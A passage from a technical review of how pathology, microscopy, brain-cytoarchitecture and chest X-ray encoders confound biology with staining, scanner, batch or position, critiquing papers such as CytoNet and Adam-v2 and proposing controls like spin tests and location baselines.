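| Benign, hospital B | 90 | 0 | −1 |

The hospitals' averages differ by 13. The stain accounts for 5 of that and the patients for the other 8, but the subtraction removes all 13. The true average difference between malignant and benign patches is 10. The measured difference was 14 before the correction and is 3.6 after it.

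Comparing malignant patches with malignant patches gives the right answer, 15 − 10 = 5. This requires labels and at least one kind of tissue that both hospitals supplied. If hospital A had sent only malignant tissue and hospital B only benign tissue, nothing in the data could separate the effect of the stain from that of the disease. This can easily happen by accident. In TCGA, each code for the source of a tissue sample stands for one institution and one cancer type, so if these codes are used as hospital labels, each label covers only one cancer type. Similarly, if staining changes gradually along the brain, its effect is hard to separate from that of position.

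De Jong and colleagues doubt that anyone can remove the signature after training without bias, because patients differ between centres. Carretero and colleagues tested a standard correction, ComBat, which estimates a shift and a rescaling for each centre and is designed to preserve biological variation. It lowered their summary score in 34 of 48 settings, and the average change over all 48 was a drop of 0.63 percentage points. The effect ranged from a gain of 7.8 points for CONCH on Camelyon slides to a loss of 8.5 for KEEP on breast cancer slides. If the correction removed disease signal, we would expect losses, and we would expect them to grow with the association. The summary score can't be used to check whether they did, because it averages over all values of V.

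### Training on matched images

Images of the same tissue under different conditions avoid much of this difficulty, because the disease stays the same while the stain or scanner changes. The PLISM dataset provides 91 such aligned slides, made by staining neighbouring sections of 46 human tissue types in 13 ways and scanning each on seven scanners.

*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) uses PLISM to retrain existing encoders. Each encoder is trained to match a patch made with one combination of stain and scanner to the patch from the same location among 900 candidates that all share another combination. Because the candidates all have the same stain and scanner signature, that signature cannot help identify the match. Across seven encoders, the average PathoROB index ranged from 0.47 to 0.86 before retraining and from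 0.84 to 0.91 afterwards. The team also used the index to choose which stage of training to keep, so these figures may slightly overstate the improvement.

In July 2026, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues reported similar gains for ten encoders in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, with the average index rising from 0.72 to 0.87. They did not publish the method. They also ran k-means on Phikon-v2's embeddings of Camelyon patches from five hospitals and measured agreement with the adjusted Rand index, which is about 0 for chance and 1 for a perfect match. Fine-tuning lowered the clusters' agreement with hospital from 0.46 to 0.01 and raised their agreement with tumour status from 0.00 to 0.67, although none of the five hospitals had contributed to the fine-tuning.

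The original clusters also suggest that this signature came mainly from the scanners. Patches from the three hospitals that used the same scanner model formed a single cluster, while the other two hospitals each used a different scanner and formed separate clusters. If differences between patients had been the main cause, patches from the first three hospitals should have separated too.

This kind of training directly rewards low sensitivity to stain and scanner, so finding it afterwards is little evidence that the features capture biology. Tasks that played no part in the training provide better evidence. Filiot and colleagues found that the average score on 63 slide-level tasks, including predicting mutations and survival, rose from 54.9 to 56.6. This modest improvement suggests that removing the signature need not remove useful information. However, Phikon's index on Camelyon reached only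 0.24, and matched images can correct only for conditions that differ between them. PLISM varies stains and scanners, but hospitals also differ in how they fix tissue and how thickly they cut it.

### Separating batches without labels

Batch effects also occur within a single laboratory. In drug discovery, researchers grow cells on many plates, disrupt a gene in some of the cells, then stain and photograph them all. The plates differ for technical reasons that researchers cannot fully record. Nelson and colleagues had used independent component analysis (ICA) to recover factors in rendered scenes. They also tested whether it could separate technical differences from biological ones in the features of OpenPhenom, a masked autoencoder for microscope images of cells.

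They first whitened the features, which makes them uncorrelated with equal variance, and then used ICA to choose a rotation. For comparison, they also rotated the whitened features at random. For each gene, they trained a classifier based on decision trees to distinguish cells with that gene disrupted from 22,062 untreated controls, and tested it on plates not used in training. The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the chance that the classifier ranks a random disrupted sample above a random control. Guessing would score 0.5. The last column shows how much higher the AUROC was with the most useful quarter of the features than with the rest.

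| Features | AUROC, average of six genes | Advantage of the most useful quarter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.690 | 16.3 |
| Whitened | 0.717 | 33.2 |
| Whitened, then ICA | 0.733 | 38.6 |
| Whitened, then random rotation | 0.703 | 28.7 |

ICA scored highest for all six genes. For PLK1, whose disruption was the easiest to detect, it raised the AUROC only from 0.803 to 0.815. The random rotation did worse than ICA, so the choice of axes matters.

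Nelson and colleagues conclude that ICA disentangles biological variation from batch effects. This is true in a limited sense, because a rotation removes no information and leaves all distances unchanged. A linear probe can identify the plate exactly as well after the rotation as before, and every image keeps the same neighbours. The classifier benefits because decision trees use one feature at a time, which makes plate differences easier to avoid if they are in separate features. The experiment measured which features held the biological information, but not which held the plate information. Training a probe to identify the plate from the most useful quarter of the features would test the separation directly.

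The theory behind ICA assumes that the factors are independent, which would require the disrupted cells to be spread evenly across the plates. Some plates in this collection held only controls, so knowing the plate gave some information about whether a gene had been disrupted. If plate and disruption were more strongly associated, ICA would have the same problem as subtracting a hospital's average, because there would be no sound basis for attributing the shared variation to the plate or to the gene.

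## Comparing embeddings with the anatomy of the brain and body

In brain tissue, position is associated with nearly everything researchers want to measure. Neighbouring patches of the cortex, the folded sheet of grey matter on the brain's surface, tend to have similar cells and functions, and often similar staining. An encoder whose features vary with position will therefore seem to match almost any map of the brain.

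An anatomically organised feature space should have distances or clusters that match independently established anatomy more closely than position, the training objective and tissue handling can explain.

### Training on location

Anatomists divide the cortex into areas by its cytoarchitecture, the way its cells are arranged in layers. Motor cortex, for example, contains unusually large neurons called Betz cells. In *CytoNet*, Schiffer, Boztoprak and colleagues (2025) trained an encoder on microscope images of the cortex. They used one million patches, each about 4 millimetres wide, from more than 4,000 sections of nine human brains, and kept five other brains out of training.

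Every patch has approximate coordinates in a shared reference brain, so the team could compute the distance between any two patches, even from different people. The training loss, SpatialNCE, uses these distances in place of positive pairs:

$$\ell_i = -\frac{1}{\sum_{j\neq i} w_{ij}}\sum_{j \neq i} w_{ij}\,\log\frac{\exp(z_i\cdot z_j/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(z_i\cdot z_k/\tau)}, \qquad w_{ij} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|p_i-p_j\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

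Here $p_i$ is the position of patch $i$ and $z_i$ is its output vector, scaled to length 1. SpatialNCE treats every other patch in the batch as a partner to some degree, whereas InfoNCE gives each image one correct partner. The bandwidth $\sigma$ is 10 millimetres, so the weight is 0.88 for patches 5 millimetres apart, 0.61 at 10, 0.14 at 20 and 0.01 at 30. The encoder receives only the image, not the coordinates.

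The loss is lowest when the fractions inside the logarithm are proportional to the weights. For vectors of length 1, this means

$$\|z_i - z_j\|^2 = \frac{\tau}{\sigma^2}\,\|p_i-p_j\|^2 + \text{constant}$$

An encoder that minimised SpatialNCE perfectly would reproduce distances in the brain as distances between its embeddings. No encoder can do this exactly, because the embeddings have to lie on a sphere and an image may not contain enough information to show where in the brain it comes from. Distant pairs also have almost no weight in the loss, so the match matters mainly for locations within a few centimetres of each other.

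An earlier network had distance as its explicit target. Spitzer, Kiwitz and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Cytoarchitectonic Segmentation of Human Brain Areas with Self-supervised Siamese Networks*, trained on pairs of patches from a single brain and minimised

$$\big|\,\|f(x_1)-f(x_2)\|^2 - y\,\big|$$

where $y$ is the distance between the patches along the folded surface. A second term rewarded the network for predicting each patch's coordinates. Schiffer and colleagues argue that this kind of training imprints the geometry of the cortex on the features, whereas SpatialNCE can retain variation that location does not explain. The formula for the minimum suggests that the two objectives are closer than that. CytoNet has more freedom mainly because its loss acts only on the output of a projection head.

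The 2018 network was trained to map equal steps along the cortex to equal steps in feature space, but Spitzer and colleagues found unusually large steps at the border between the primary and secondary visual areas, in section after section. The images must change abruptly there. However, large steps also appeared where the cortex folds sharply and where the blade had cut it at a slant, so a large step alone does not identify a border between areas.

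### Location enters the map twice

Schiffer and colleagues' UMAP plot of CytoNet's features shows patches from the same cortical area lying together. The team labelled each patch with the most probable area at its coordinates in the Julich Brain Atlas, which anatomists built by marking borders in stained sections, some from the same brains as the patches.

Location therefore determines both the training signal and the colours on the map, so an encoder that recorded only a rough position for each patch would also group the colours. The team also compared average cosine similarities between areas, which correlated at 0.82 across brains. An encoder that recorded only position would produce a correlation here too, because areas that are neighbours in one brain are neighbours in all of them.

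The map contains some information about tissue. The encoder never receives coordinates, so the features of a new brain can follow position only if the cells, the staining or something else in the image varies consistently with position. To find out what varies, we need results that location alone would not produce.

### The gap at the central sulcus

The central sulcus is a deep groove between motor cortex and somatosensory cortex, which processes touch. These areas are physically close, so SpatialNCE rewards similar embeddings for them. The map still shows a gap between them, which is the best evidence in the plot because the objective discourages it.

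The gap between motor and somatosensory cortex also has a plausible anatomical cause. Motor cortex is 3.3 to 4.5 millimetres thick, the neighbouring somatosensory area is about 2 millimetres thick, and their layers look different. But UMAP can exaggerate gaps, and the 2018 network's features changed abruptly at folds of any kind. A firmer test would use the full features and compare pairs of patches across the central sulcus with pairs equally far apart across other grooves that separate more similar areas.

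### Cell density and left-right position

Several of CytoNet's tests use BigBrain, a three-dimensional reconstruction of one of the nine training brains. Linear regression on 32 components of CytoNet's features predicted cell density in the different cortical layers with an $R^2$ between 0.28 and 0.62. Brightness profiles from the cortical surface to the white matter reached at most 0.12, even with cortical thickness and curvature added. A baseline that used only each patch's coordinates explained little of the variance, except in layer IV, where its $R^2$ reached 0.36.

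The coordinates-only baseline is a sensible control, but this version is weak because a linear function of three coordinates can only rise or fall steadily in one direction. If density were high in the middle of the brain and low at both ends, the baseline would score about zero even if position determined density completely. The densities also come from the same kind of image that the encoder receives, so even an encoder with random weights might predict them fairly well. Leaving BigBrain out of training hardly changed most of these scores, however, so the features do contain information about cells in a brain that was not used in training.

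The $R^2$ for predicting left-right position in BigBrain fell from 0.71 to 0.02 when the team replaced BigBrain with another brain in the training data. The two hemispheres are close to mirror images, and the team also flipped and rotated patches at random during training. A patch's anatomy might therefore show how far it lies from the midline, but hardly on which side, and without the side a linear prediction of left-right position scores about zero. The 0.71 probably came from peculiarities of BigBrain's two hemispheres that the encoder had learned in training, rather than from a general difference between left and right.

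Regression models fitted to BigBrain's features and applied to other brains show the same dependence. The left-right error was about 20 millimetres for brains in the training set and 39 to 42 millimetres for the five held-out brains. The held-out result is no better than always guessing the midline, which would be off by about 35 millimetres, since a brain is roughly 140 millimetres wide. Front-to-back errors also roughly doubled, from 11–16 millimetres to 22–30.

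### Naming areas in a new brain

The most direct test of whether embeddings capture anatomy is whether a probe can predict the area a patch comes from, using borders that experts drew in sections of the same brain. Schiffer and colleagues trained a linear probe on 113 areas. They scored it with macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each area, then averages the results over areas, giving a value from 0 to 1.

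| Brains tested | Encoder trained on them | Probe trained on them | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight "seen" brains, new sections | Yes | Yes | 0.72 |
| One "transfer" brain | Yes | No | 0.38 |
| Five "unseen" brains | No | No | 0.30 |

The top score partly measures interpolation, since every fifth annotated section was held out and most test patches have close neighbours in the training sections. On the unseen brains, CytoNet's score of 0.30 is far above chance, higher than the 0.12 of the pathology encoder Virchow2, and slightly higher than the 0.28 of a network trained on area labels. Two other versions of CytoNet reached 0.32.

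The features from unseen brains do contain information about areas, despite the low score. On one of these brains, a probe trained on other brains scored 0.25, while a probe trained on that brain's own labels scored 0.69. The directions that separate areas in one brain work poorly in another.

Ten more rounds of self-supervised training on this brain raised the first score from 0.25 to 0.47 without any area labels. But that training used the brain's coordinates, which carry a good deal of information about the area. The natural baseline is to look up each patch's position in the atlas and take the most probable area, without an encoder. Schiffer and colleagues do not report this baseline, so we can't tell how much of the 0.47 depends on the images.

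They report that about 80% of the errors in seen and transfer brains fell in an area next to the correct one, and they attribute this to borders that experts also find difficult. An encoder that captured only approximate position would make the same kind of error.

CytoNet's training on location in the Jülich brains, however, gave no advantage on an atlas from another laboratory until the team fine-tuned the whole network. On sections from one donor in the Allen Adult Human Brain Atlas, a probe on CytoNet's frozen features scored 0.46 across 95 areas, and a probe on Virchow2's scored 0.49. Fine-tuning raised CytoNet's score to 0.65.

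### Why the brains form separate clusters

On the UMAP plot, each brain forms its own cluster, with a similar arrangement of areas inside. Schiffer and colleagues measure the grouping with the Calinski–Harabasz index, which is 3,353 for brains and 738 for areas. These figures are hard to compare. The index is

$$\mathrm{CH} = \frac{B/(k-1)}{W/(n-k)}$$

where $B$ is the spread between groups, $W$ the spread within them, $k$ the number of groups and $n$ the number of patches. Dividing by $k-1$ penalises a grouping with many groups, and there are 14 brains but more than 130 areas. If we undo that division, the ratio of $B$ to $W$ is about twice as large for areas as for brains. But a finer grouping almost always accounts for more of the spread, so that comparison isn't fair either. Brain is the stronger grouping by the published index, and which one dominates the distances is an open question.

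The separation of brains is still striking, because nothing in SpatialNCE rewards it. The loss weights two patches 5 millimetres apart the same whether they come from one person or two. The projection head's output, on which the loss acts, mixes the brains more but is much worse for identifying brain areas, with a macro-F1 of 0.38 on the seen brains instead of 0.72.

Schiffer and colleagues suggest a biological explanation, because cytoarchitecture can vary more between people than between two areas in one person. They also say that batch effects could be responsible and that the cause remains unclear. Their data can't distinguish the two explanations because a laboratory fixes and embeds each brain as a whole, so differences between people coincide with differences in preparation, just as differences between hospitals can coincide with differences in disease. One way to separate them would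 be to stain alternate sections of the same brain in two batches. If the two batches then formed separate clusters, differences in staining would be enough to produce them.

The problem also arises without training on location. Schiffer, Amunts and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Representation Learning for Whole Brain Cytoarchitectonic Mapping*, trained a network to give patches from the same brain area similar features, regardless of which brain they came from. Two of the ten clusters they found consisted mainly of higher visual areas, but one came mostly from two brains and the other mostly from three others.

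### Blood vessels and bandwidth

Training with ordinary augmentations groups the same kind of tissue quite differently. In that 2020 paper, early experiments with augmentations alone gave features that followed landmarks such as blood vessels. The CytoNet team saw the same thing when they trained SimCLR on cortex patches. The three nearest neighbours of each of four patches mostly shared its pattern of vessels or tissue shape rather than its brain area. Four examples are few, but the probe results are consistent with them, as SimCLR's features gave low macro-F1 scores on the seen brains, between 0.06 and 0.25.

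Schiffer and colleagues describe this as shortcut learning. It results from the choice of positive pairs. A branching vessel survives rotation, blurring and a change of contrast, so it helps SimCLR to recognise two copies of one patch. It does not help with SpatialNCE, because the paired patch, a few millimetres away, has different vessels. SpatialNCE instead favours features that change slowly across the cortex. These include cytoarchitecture, but can also include a gradual drift in staining from one section to the next. The team warns about this for front-to-back position, because BigBrain was sectioned in that direction.

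The bandwidth $\sigma$ determines how slowly a property has to change. At 10 millimetres, the loss pulls the features of a small area towards those of its neighbours, and Schiffer and colleagues acknowledge that a larger bandwidth may blur sharp borders or areas that consist of scattered pieces. When they colour the surface of each brain by the main components of the features, smooth gradients appear, but we would expect this loss to produce them even if the cortex consisted of sharply distinct areas. Training again with $\sigma$ at 5 and at 20 millimetres would show whether the width of the gradients changes with the bandwidth.

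The team compared straight-line distance with distance along the cortical sheet. The two walls of a groove are close in a straight line but farther apart along the sheet. If CytoNet works because the cortex is continuous, distance along the sheet should give better results, but it lowered macro-F1 by 0.015 to 0.050. The comparison is not quite fair, because distances along the sheet are longer and the team kept the same bandwidth, which left each patch with fewer close partners.

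### Smooth maps agree by chance

If the cells in a feature map and the activity in a brain scan both vary smoothly across the cortex, the two maps can correlate strongly even when they are unrelated. This happens because of spatial autocorrelation, the tendency of nearby places to have similar values. Koussis, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Generation of surrogate brain maps preserving spatial autocorrelation*, explain that it reduces the effective number of observations. If two unrelated maps have 400 independent values each, their correlation has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{400} = 0.05$, so a correlation of 0.25 would be very unlikely to arise by chance. If the maps are so smooth that they carry only as much information as 16 independent values, the standard deviation is 0.25, and the same correlation could easily arise by chance.

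A common measure of autocorrelation is Moran's I, which Bazinet, Liu and Misic (2025), in *The effect of spherical projection on spin tests for brain maps*, define as

$$I = \frac{1}{W_0}\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,z_i z_j$$

Here $z_i$ is the value at place $i$, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, the weight $w_{ij}$ is larger when places $i$ and $j$ are closer together, and $W_0$ is the sum of the weights.

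Suppose 16 places form a ring. Cells are dense at places 1 to 8 and sparse at the rest, and a brain network covers places 2 to 9. The two maps agree at 14 of the 16 places. If we count only adjacent places as neighbours, 14 of the 16 neighbouring pairs on the density map have the same value and two have opposite values, so Moran's I is (14 − 2)/16 = 0.75.

We can test the agreement by rotating the density map around the ring, which keeps its Moran's I at 0.75. Three of the 16 rotations agree with the network at 14 places or more, for a p-value of 0.19, so any two half-rings agree this well fairly often. Shuffling the density map instead gives a p-value of 0.005, because only 65 of the 12,870 ways to choose eight dense places agree with the network this well. Shuffling is a less fair test because almost every shuffled map has a Moran's I near zero, so it mostly detects that both real maps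 are smooth.

The spin test builds a null baseline for comparing maps of the cortex. The researcher inflates the surface of each hemisphere into a sphere, rotates one map by a random angle, returns it to the folded surface and recomputes the statistic, typically repeating the rotation a thousand times or more. Each rotated map keeps roughly the smoothness of the original.

The spin test only roughly preserves a map's smoothness because inflating the folded cortex into a sphere distorts distances. Bazinet and colleagues simulated unrelated maps and counted how often the test found a significant match at the 5% level. The rate was 5%, as it should be, for maps made on a sphere, but it was higher for maps made on the folded cortex and rose with their smoothness. In their simulations, dropping the most distorted 77.5% of rotations brought the rate back to 5%. Koussis and colleagues avoid the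 sphere. They break a map down into wave patterns, from coarse to fine, and randomly mix patterns of similar wavelength, which preserves how much the map varies at each scale.

### Do the features match brain networks?

Schiffer and colleagues used a spin test to check whether CytoNet's features carry information about brain function. They used a linear classifier to try to predict where points in BigBrain's tissue fall on three functional maps, which were drawn from scans of brain activity. Yeo7 and Yeo17 divide the cortex into 7 and 17 networks, and DiFuMo64 divides it into 64 components. The classifier used either 32 components of CytoNet's features or the points' coordinates alone. The team kept neighbouring points together when splitting the data, so most of a test point's closest neighbours were not in the training set.

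For the spin test, the team rotated the functional map, retrained both classifiers and recorded CytoNet's advantage over the coordinates. They calculated this advantage independently of the rounded scores. The table's p-values are corrected for testing three maps.

| Functional map | Macro-F1, coordinates | Macro-F1, CytoNet | Advantage in spin test | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yeo7 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.230 | 0.071 |
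| Yeo17 | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.250 | 0.008 |
| DiFuMo64 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.059 | 0.951 |

Only Yeo17 remains significant after correction. When the team left BigBrain out of training, the advantages were somewhat smaller but the pattern was the same, with a corrected p-value of 0.011 for Yeo17. Cytoarchitecture therefore seems to carry some information about these 17 networks beyond what smoothness explains, although the bias that Bazinet and colleagues found means the true p-values may be somewhat higher. Yeo7 may also be related to the tissue, since its p-value was 0.036 before correction and its advantage was nearly as large.

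The DiFuMo64 results show why the spin test was necessary. CytoNet's features predicted the real map better than coordinates did, but their advantage was at least as large on about 95% of the rotated maps, which have no true relation to the underlying tissue. With 32 smooth features, a classifier can fit almost any smooth map better than with three coordinates. Beating a coordinates-only baseline is therefore not enough to show that the features reflect the tissue, and the cell-density results would also benefit from a similar null baseline.

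### Finding areas without labels

Schiffer and colleagues also asked whether clustering could help anatomists subdivide the cortex. They tested the frontal pole and Broca's region, which experts had already divided into two areas each, by running k-means with $k = 2$ on patches from three brains. In both hemispheres, CytoNet's clusters matched the known areas better than clusters from Virchow2 or from brightness profiles, whether experts or the atlas had outlined the region.

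In this experiment, the researchers supplied the region and the number of areas, $k$. When they tried to choose $k$ from the data, five standard criteria, including the silhouette and cluster stability, did not give one consistent number across regions and brains. They conclude that the features alone are not enough to discover areas.

Even the match at $k = 2$ may be partly due to location. If features change smoothly with position, k-means tends to split a region into two adjoining pieces, which is how the known areas are arranged. Virchow2 was trained without a location signal, so it lacked this advantage. Running k-means on the coordinates alone would show how well the known areas can be recovered without any information about the cells.

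### Part and whole in chest X-rays

Other encoders have anatomical relations written into their loss. Adam-v2, which Hosseinzadeh Taher, Gotway and Liang (2024) present in *Representing Part-Whole Hierarchies in Foundation Models by Learning Localizability, Composability, and Decomposability*, trains mainly on chest X-rays with three terms:

- Localizability makes a patch's embedding agree with those of crops of different sizes around nearly the same centre.
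- Composability cuts a patch into four parts and makes a combination of their embeddings match the embedding of the whole.
- Decomposability works in the other direction and predicts the embeddings of the parts from that of the whole.

The team then measured the cosine similarity between the embeddings of whole patches and the combined embeddings of their parts. It was close to 1 for Adam-v2 and lower for other self-supervised encoders. This confirms that training succeeded, but it does not reveal anything new about lungs, because the same loss would also train an encoder to match the embedding of a gravel photograph to the combined embeddings of its four quarters.

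Hosseinzadeh Taher and colleagues describe another property as emergent because no term of the loss rewards it directly. They chose two points on an X-ray and a third on the line between them, and found that the weighted average of the first two embeddings was very similar to the embedding at the third. The cosine similarity needs a baseline, because if all embeddings share a large component, any two will have a cosine near 1. For example, the cosine between (10, 1) and (10, −1) is 0.98. Comparing the average with the embedding of a random point on the same X-ray would show how much of the similarity depends on choosing the right point.

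Comparisons between patients give better evidence, because each term of the loss compares only views of a single image. On a t-SNE map of ten landmarks from 1,000 X-rays, Adam-v2's embeddings grouped by landmark, while encoders trained on the same X-rays with other objectives mixed the landmarks. After fine-tuning on three labelled X-rays, Adam-v2 also outlined the collarbones with an overlap score of 73.6%, compared with 56.9% for LVM-Med, an encoder trained on 1.3 million medical images.

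Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *ACE*, make this distinction explicit by reporting "learned" and "emergent" properties under separate headings. Their encoder also learns to compose and decompose patches. To test one learned property, they blank out a region of an X-ray, subtract the embedding of the altered image from that of the original, and check whether the difference matches the embedding of the missing region. ACE scored 89.01% and DINO 58.88%. BYOL, another self-supervised method, scored 3.12%, which is what guessing among the 32 images in a batch would give. ACE had to generalise a little because the test differs from its training task, but the other encoders had no comparable training.

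Zhou and colleagues describe landmark matching between patients as an emergent property of their model. They matched 13 landmarks by nearest features, with an average error of 61 pixels on images 1,024 pixels wide. The encoder receives each patch by itself, so it mostly has to recognise the anatomy, except near the image edges, where black padding fills part of the 448-pixel patch and reveals its position.

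Whether an error of 61 pixels is small depends on how much the landmarks move between images. Hospitals take chest X-rays in a standard pose, so a collarbone appears in much the same place in every image. The method should therefore beat a baseline that assumes the landmark has the same coordinates in both images, but Zhou and colleagues do not report that baseline's error. They could also shift each X-ray by a random amount before matching, which would increase the baseline's error but should have little effect on an encoder that recognises collarbones.

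### Testing one border

Researchers could test whether an encoder such as CytoNet separates areas 44 and 45, the two parts of Broca's region, because their cells differ. They would start with a border that an expert drew in the sections of a held-out brain, since an atlas border depends only on position. They would then compare pairs of patches on opposite sides of the border with pairs inside one area, with the patches in every pair 5 millimetres apart. If the features followed location alone, the average distance in feature space would be the same for both kinds of pair.

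Folds and slanted cuts can also produce large steps, so the two sets of pairs need to match in curvature and cutting angle. To allow for smoothness, the researchers could move the border to many other places on the cortex without changing its shape, and measure the step at each one. The step at the true border should be larger than the steps at most of the false ones.

Each brain counts as one independent test, however many patches it contains. If the border made no difference, the true step would exceed the median false step in about half of all brains. The probability of this happening in all five held-out brains would be 1/32, or about 0.03.

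A consistent result would show that the tissue changes at the border. The researchers could check that SpatialNCE did not create the pattern by repeating the measurements with an MAE trained on the same patches without coordinates. They would also need to stain some sections separately, in case the two areas take up the dye differently for reasons unrelated to how their cells are arranged.
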